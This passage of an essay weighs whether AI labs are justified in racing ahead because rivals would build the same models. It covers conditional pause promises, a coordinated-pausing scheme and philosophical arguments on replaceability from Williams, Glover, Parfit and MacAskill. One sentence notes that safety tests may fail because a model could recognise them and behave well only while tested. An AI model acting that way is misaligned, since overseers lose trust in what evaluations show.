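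Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors has a different weakness because it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful. If there are four, and each has an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four do is 41%. If one lab falls short, Anthropic is released from the promise, even if the other three meet the standard.

The promise gives rivals a small reason to be open. A lab that wants Anthropic to take more care can make that more likely by proving that it is careful itself. Secrecy makes that less likely, because Anthropic can't get strong evidence about the lab's safeguards.

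Defenders can reply that the clauses describe incentives that would exist without them. In Gan's model, labs refuse to delay alone even without a written rule, so deleting the clauses might change nothing. This objection is serious, and the incentives probably explain much of the labs' behaviour. But Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because it expected a problem that it said had not yet arisen. Other companies can now cite that decision as evidence that even a lab known for caution won't stop alone. The pauses of 2026 are modest evidence to the contrary, since both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training without waiting for the other.

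### "We stop if you stop"

A lab that won't stop alone can still promise to stop if its competitors do. Anthropic came close in June 2026, when it said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it didn't add a commitment to do so when it revised its policy in July. By November, Amodei was calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", although he also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. As worded, that promise depends on Anthropic changing its mind about whether AI can be built safely, not on what rivals do.

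Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a scheme with a more definite trigger. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outsiders working with them, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses some of its research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work.
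4. The developers study the dangerous capability and put safeguards in place.
5. They resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to run a coordinated pause. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement to pause, or hire the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models failed its tests. A government could also require both the tests and the pauses.

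Under the scheme, a lab loses less by finding a danger. Under a unilateral rule, a lab that tests thoroughly may have to stop while competitors that test less carry on, which gives it a reason to test less thoroughly. If every lab stops, the one that found the problem roughly keeps its place in the race. In the earlier example, the lab with a two-month lead could take four months to fix its model and still be first.

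The scheme also has weaknesses. It relies on tests that a model might recognise and behave well on. The labs would have to agree on what counts as related work, because a broad definition would stop harmless research and a narrow one would be easy to evade. Competitors who hear of a failed test also learn that a dangerous capability is within reach. A developer outside the scheme could continue while everyone in it waited.

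### What would make the promise credible

Rivals must be able to see whether a lab has stopped, so the evaluators inside each company would need permission to report a breach within days.

The promise must also be hard to withdraw. Anthropic's current rules require it to publish a new version of its policy by the day it takes effect, so it could drop a promise and act on the change the same day. A three-month notice period would be longer than the usual lag between leading American labs, so competitors could prepare and governments could object before anyone gained much of a lead. The board would have to have no power to shorten the period once the company wanted to drop the promise.

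A fine might help, but it would have to exceed what a lab expected to gain by breaking the pause, which could be a very large sum.

One lab also has to commit before the others. Labs could avoid this by signing a pledge that binds nobody until every named competitor has signed, as some treaties take effect only after enough countries ratify them. Anthropic could then sign without falling behind if OpenAI and Google refused. Its decision to sign or refuse would also show whether it objects to pausing at all or only to pausing alone. But a single competitor could block the pledge by refusing to sign. If the pledge required only some of the signatures, the labs that signed would have to accept that the others might overtake them.

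Competitors who agree to delay their products may also violate antitrust law, a risk that Alaga and Schuett consider a particular obstacle. A law that required the pause would largely avoid this problem. In November, Amodei proposed principles for legislation, one of which would block the training or deployment of models past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Anthropic made a very similar promise for itself in 2023, but the legislation would bind every company it covered.

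The US government has already held models back. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in the summer of 2026 to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But the government gave few rules or explanations, so no lab could have relied on it to restrain a competitor. American law also can't require a Chinese lab to stop. Some experts therefore favour an agreement between countries modelled on nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can check that the other keeps to them.

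## Whether being replaceable justifies going ahead

Suppose a lab honestly concludes that if it doesn't build a dangerous model, a rival will build the same one two months later. The lab then knows that holding back would gain only two months, but not whether it ought to build the model. Philosophers have argued about this question since the 1970s, often using weapons research as an example.

### George and the keener chemist

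Smart and Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism for and against*, take opposite sides on utilitarianism, which judges acts only by their consequences. Bernard Williams, the critic, describes a chemist called George who has small children, poor health and no job. An older colleague can get him a post in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague points out that if George refuses, the work will go on anyway and the post will go to a man with no such scruples, who will probably push the research along faster.

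A utilitarian would tell George to accept the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons would be developed more slowly. Williams disagrees, arguing that utilitarianism makes people as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do, and so leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for our own acts. George cares deeply about opposing these weapons, and Williams sees expecting him to drop that commitment because of what another chemist would do as an attack on his integrity.

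Williams is less sure about a second case. Jim, a traveller, comes across soldiers who are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot them all. Williams thinks Jim should probably accept, but he doesn't think this is obvious. He also insists that if Jim refuses, it is Pedro who kills the captives, and that the captain would be lying if he told Jim "you leave me with no alternative".

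The main reply to Williams is that people like George keep their own hands clean but leave other people worse off. Glover (2003) makes this case in *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of his 1975 essay "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He discusses Solzhenitsyn's view that a brave person may be unable to keep lies out of the world but can refuse to take part in them, and thinks it gives too much weight to one's own purity. He says we can admire the character of someone who refuses and still think that refusing was a mistake.

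A company doesn't have a conscience or a life's work as George does, so the argument from integrity applies better to its employees. Jacob Coxon could reasonably leave Anthropic over its part in the race even if the company filled his job within a week. The argument about responsibility applies to companies more easily. Williams thought George had good reason not to help make the weapons, even though George wouldn't have fired them himself. A lab may likewise have good reason not to build a model that criminals could misuse, even if it considers the criminals responsible for the harm.

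### Small differences and no difference

Glover distinguishes acts that make a small difference from acts that make none. He imagines a hundred armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes one bean from every plate instead. Each claims to have harmed nobody, because no villager could notice the loss of a single bean, but the villagers go just as hungry. Glover concludes that each bandit has done a hundredth of the total harm, the same as when he stole a whole lunch.

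A lab can make the bandits' mistake about speed by ignoring effects too small to notice. Suppose ten product launches each cause rivals to release their next models three days earlier. If the effects add up, the ten launches bring AI forward by a month, so each lab should count the three days its launch adds.

"If I don't do it, someone else will" is a stronger claim, because the total harm might be the same either way. Glover accepts that this can happen. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), he holds that an act that truly makes no difference isn't wrong. But he thinks people usually overlook side effects. A chemist who turns down weapons work may find something more useful to do. By refusing on principle, he may make the work a little less respectable, and he can criticise those who do it without looking like a hypocrite.

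Glover admits that these effects may be too small to matter for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, but says that someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could have much more influence by refusing. Williams says that whether an act sets a precedent depends on how public it is and on the standing of the person who does it. He dismisses the effect in George's case partly because George isn't prominent enough. A frontier lab is prominent, so it can't dismiss the effect as quickly.

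Williams also warns that people too readily accept far-fetched side effects that support the respectable answer. The warning is fair here, since no leading lab clearly slowed down in 2026 because another had paused. But some side effects don't depend on what rivals do. A lab that drops a dangerous project can put its staff and chips to better use.

Another common response is to ask what would happen if everyone acted this way. Glover doesn't think this helps. If we take into account that others will go ahead anyway, the answer is the same as when we ask about one person's act. If we ignore that fact, the answer can be terrible advice. A country might disarm because universal disarmament would be best, and then be destroyed by a neighbour that kept its weapons.

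### Harm that several people do together

Kagan (2011) explains why some of these cases are a problem for anyone who judges acts by their results. If enough people do something, the outcome is bad, yet what any one of them does seems to make no difference. Suppose two factories empty their waste into a lake on the same night, and either load alone would have killed all the fish. Each owner can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway.

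Parfit (1984) argues in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if the act alone changes nothing. By this reasoning, two labs that release equally dangerous models in the same week can't excuse themselves by saying the other would have caused the harm anyway, if holding back together would have prevented it.

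This doesn't help an owner who knows the other factory will dump its waste regardless. If he stops alone, he loses money and the fish still die. One could argue that people have a reason to do their part in a good joint plan only if they can make sure the whole plan happens. This objection is strong if a lab can't influence its rivals, but weaker for companies whose chief executives talk to each other, sign joint statements and lobby the same government.

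Shrader-Frechette (1987) agrees with Parfit that we shouldn't ignore imperceptible harms to large numbers of people, but finds his three main arguments about such harms highly questionable.

### Comparing yourself with your replacement

*Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gives the most careful defence of taking a job that someone else would otherwise do. The argument begins with Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. If she hadn't taken the job, a slightly less efficient doctor would have saved nine, so she makes a difference of one life a week.

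MacAskill then applies the same comparison to harmful jobs. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company so she can give most of her salary to charity. Someone else would have done the job and caused at least as much pollution. Nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people her donations help are better off. If the people most at risk from climate change understood this, he says, they would ask her to take the job.

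The argument applies only to people who take such jobs in order to give money away, and it excludes what MacAskill calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hit man. It works best when Sophie does no more harm than her replacement would. If she does more, she must not intend the harm, and the good she does must greatly outweigh it.

His best example is Oskar Schindler, who ran factories for the Nazis and used the profits to save about 1,200 Jews. Schindler deliberately ran them less efficiently than another manager would have. George's colleague also hoped that George would be less zealous than the other chemist. A frontier lab that goes ahead because it is more careful than its rivals is different, because to stay at the frontier it has to be about as good as they are at building the technology it fears.

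Friedrich Engels is perhaps a closer comparison. He worked for a capitalist firm, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thinks this showed integrity, and a lab could say that it too sells powerful models to pay for safety research. But MacAskill also warns that people who take lucrative jobs for good reasons may gradually adopt their colleagues' values. He suggests that they publicly commit themselves in advance, so that changing course would be embarrassing. Labs have made public commitments too, but Anthropic has already withdrawn its unconditional promise to pause.

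Comparing yourself with a single replacement is often too simple. *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (Todd, 2012) points out that whoever takes your job leaves another one open, which someone else fills, and so on. Similarly, if a paused lab's researchers moved to a competitor, the effect would depend partly on whom the competitor would otherwise have hired. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (80,000 Hours, 2015) says that people need a much more detailed analysis before they can be confident that being replaceable means they have little impact.

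An even bigger problem with the comparison is that George's case has only one job, so by taking it he keeps the keener chemist out. When Anthropic builds a model, OpenAI and Google can still build theirs, so the world may get a careless lab's model as well as a careful one's.

### What a 90% chance of being replaced leaves

Even if a rival very probably would do the same, going ahead can add a good deal of harm. Suppose a lab's model would certainly cause some harm, and that if the lab held back, a rival would cause exactly the same harm with probability 0.9. If q is that probability and H is the harm, then

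expected harm added by going ahead = H − qH = (1 − q) × H

If q is 0.9, the lab adds a tenth of the harm on average, or 100 deaths if the harm is 1,000 deaths. The table compares this with two other cases.

| Case | If the lab holds back | If the lab goes ahead | Added by going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model causes 1,000 deaths, and a rival would cause the same deaths with probability 0.9 | 900 expected deaths | 1,000 deaths | 100 deaths |
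| The model causes 50 deaths a month until a remedy arrives in month 12, and a rival would certainly release the same model in month 2 | 500 deaths | 600 deaths | 100 deaths |
| Each lab's model has an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the rival builds one with probability 0.9 whatever the lab does | 9% risk | 18.1% risk | 9.1 percentage points |

In the second case, the rival is certain to follow, but the lab still causes two extra months of deaths. In the third, where the danger is loss of control, being 90% replaceable does little to justify going ahead, because the lab's model adds to the risk from the rival's.

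The same discount applies to the benefits. If a rival would probably have developed the same medicines, the lab can claim credit for only a tenth of their value. If the model's benefits are B and the rival's model would be identical, going ahead adds (1 − q) × (B − H). When the model does more harm than good, this is negative for any q below 1, so a higher chance of being replaced reduces the net harm of going ahead but can't turn it into a net benefit.

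If a lab discounts the harm it would do because a rival would cause it anyway, it should discount the benefits a rival would provide anyway too. The main thing the lab itself would lose by stopping is its profits. But much of that money would probably go to the rival's shareholders and staff instead, so the profits do little to show that the world is better off if the lab goes ahead.

### "It makes no difference" and "better us than them"

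People who defend a lab's decision to go ahead often say both that it makes no difference whether this lab builds the model and that it's better for this lab to build it than for a rival to. These claims conflict, because if this lab is the better one to build the model, for example because it's much safer, then it does matter who builds it.

A lab can claim without contradiction that its slowdown wouldn't delay AI and that its participation makes AI safer, but then the case for going ahead depends on the lab being safer than its rivals. A lab that lowers its safeguards because a competitor has lower ones, as some company policies allow, gives up part of that safety advantage.

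Being safer than the rival isn't enough either. The lab has to show that its presence lowers the risk by more than its contribution to speed raises it. Let w be the chance that the lab gets there first instead of the rival because it stayed in the race, g the reduction in risk when it does, and c the risk it adds by making everyone go faster and by building another dangerous model. Its presence lowers the total risk only if

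w × g > c

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if the rival gets there first and 12% if the lab does, and that staying in the race gives the lab a 50% chance of being first. The lab's greater care then lowers the risk by four percentage points. If the lab also adds three points by speeding up AI development and through its own models, staying in the race lowers the risk by one point overall. But if the lab has overestimated how careful it is, and the gap between its risk and the rival's is four points instead of eight, its care lowers the risk by only two points and staying in the race raises the risk by one point overall.

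If the lab also improves its competitors' practices, as Anthropic claims to, that benefit belongs on the left-hand side.

To estimate g, outsiders would need to run the same tests on each lab's unreleased models and safeguards, and look at what each lab did when caution put it at a disadvantage. The speed part of c is harder to measure because it depends on what rivals would have done without the lab. A lab's own opinion is weak evidence about either, since its competitors can say the same about themselves. If three labs each stay in the race because each believes it is the most careful, at least two of them are wrong, and all three may be speeding up the race.

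Williams says that examples like his beg questions by arbitrarily limiting what the person can do and by leaving out how the person got into the situation. Both matter here because a lab can do more than build the model or stay silent, and because the leading labs, unlike Jim, who arrived by accident, helped create the race they now give as their reason for continuing.

### What both views ask of a lab

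One view is that only outcomes count, so a lab should go ahead if doing so makes the world safer or better on balance. The other is that a lab has a special responsibility for its own actions, whatever its rivals plan to do. The two views have many of the same practical implications for labs.

If a model does more harm than good and the lab is no safer than its rival, then on both views the lab should not build it, unless the side effects of refusing are worse. Someone who cares only about outcomes objects to the added harm, however small, while someone who stresses responsibility also objects to the lab causing it. The views would differ only if the rival were certain to do exactly the same thing at the same time and the lab's model added no danger of its own. The lab would then have no reason to refuse on an outcome-based view, but it could still have one on Williams's view.

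Under both views, a lab that goes ahead should do no more harm than the rival that would have taken its place, and preferably less. The argument that someone else will do it doesn't excuse releasing a model with weaker safeguards than the rival would have used, or going ahead once the rival has stopped.

Both views also give a lab reason to try to change what its rivals will do. If it regrets that someone else would build the model, it should support laws that bind every lab and offer to stop if the others do. Glover notes that a scientist who takes weapons work while campaigning against such work will look like a hypocrite to many people. Labs that call for a slowdown while racing have the same problem, but their support for a binding law could still help it pass.

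The hardest disagreement is over a lab with strong evidence that it lowers the total risk, even though its own model might cause a catastrophe. If only outcomes count, the lab should go ahead, and refusing would be self-indulgent. Someone persuaded by Williams could answer that the lab would be imposing a serious danger on people who never agreed to it. In Jim's case, by contrast, the captives beg him to accept the captain's offer. MacAskill similarly says that the people most at risk would want Sophie to take the petrochemical job. Nobody has shown that the public would ask any of the labs to go ahead if it understood the risks.
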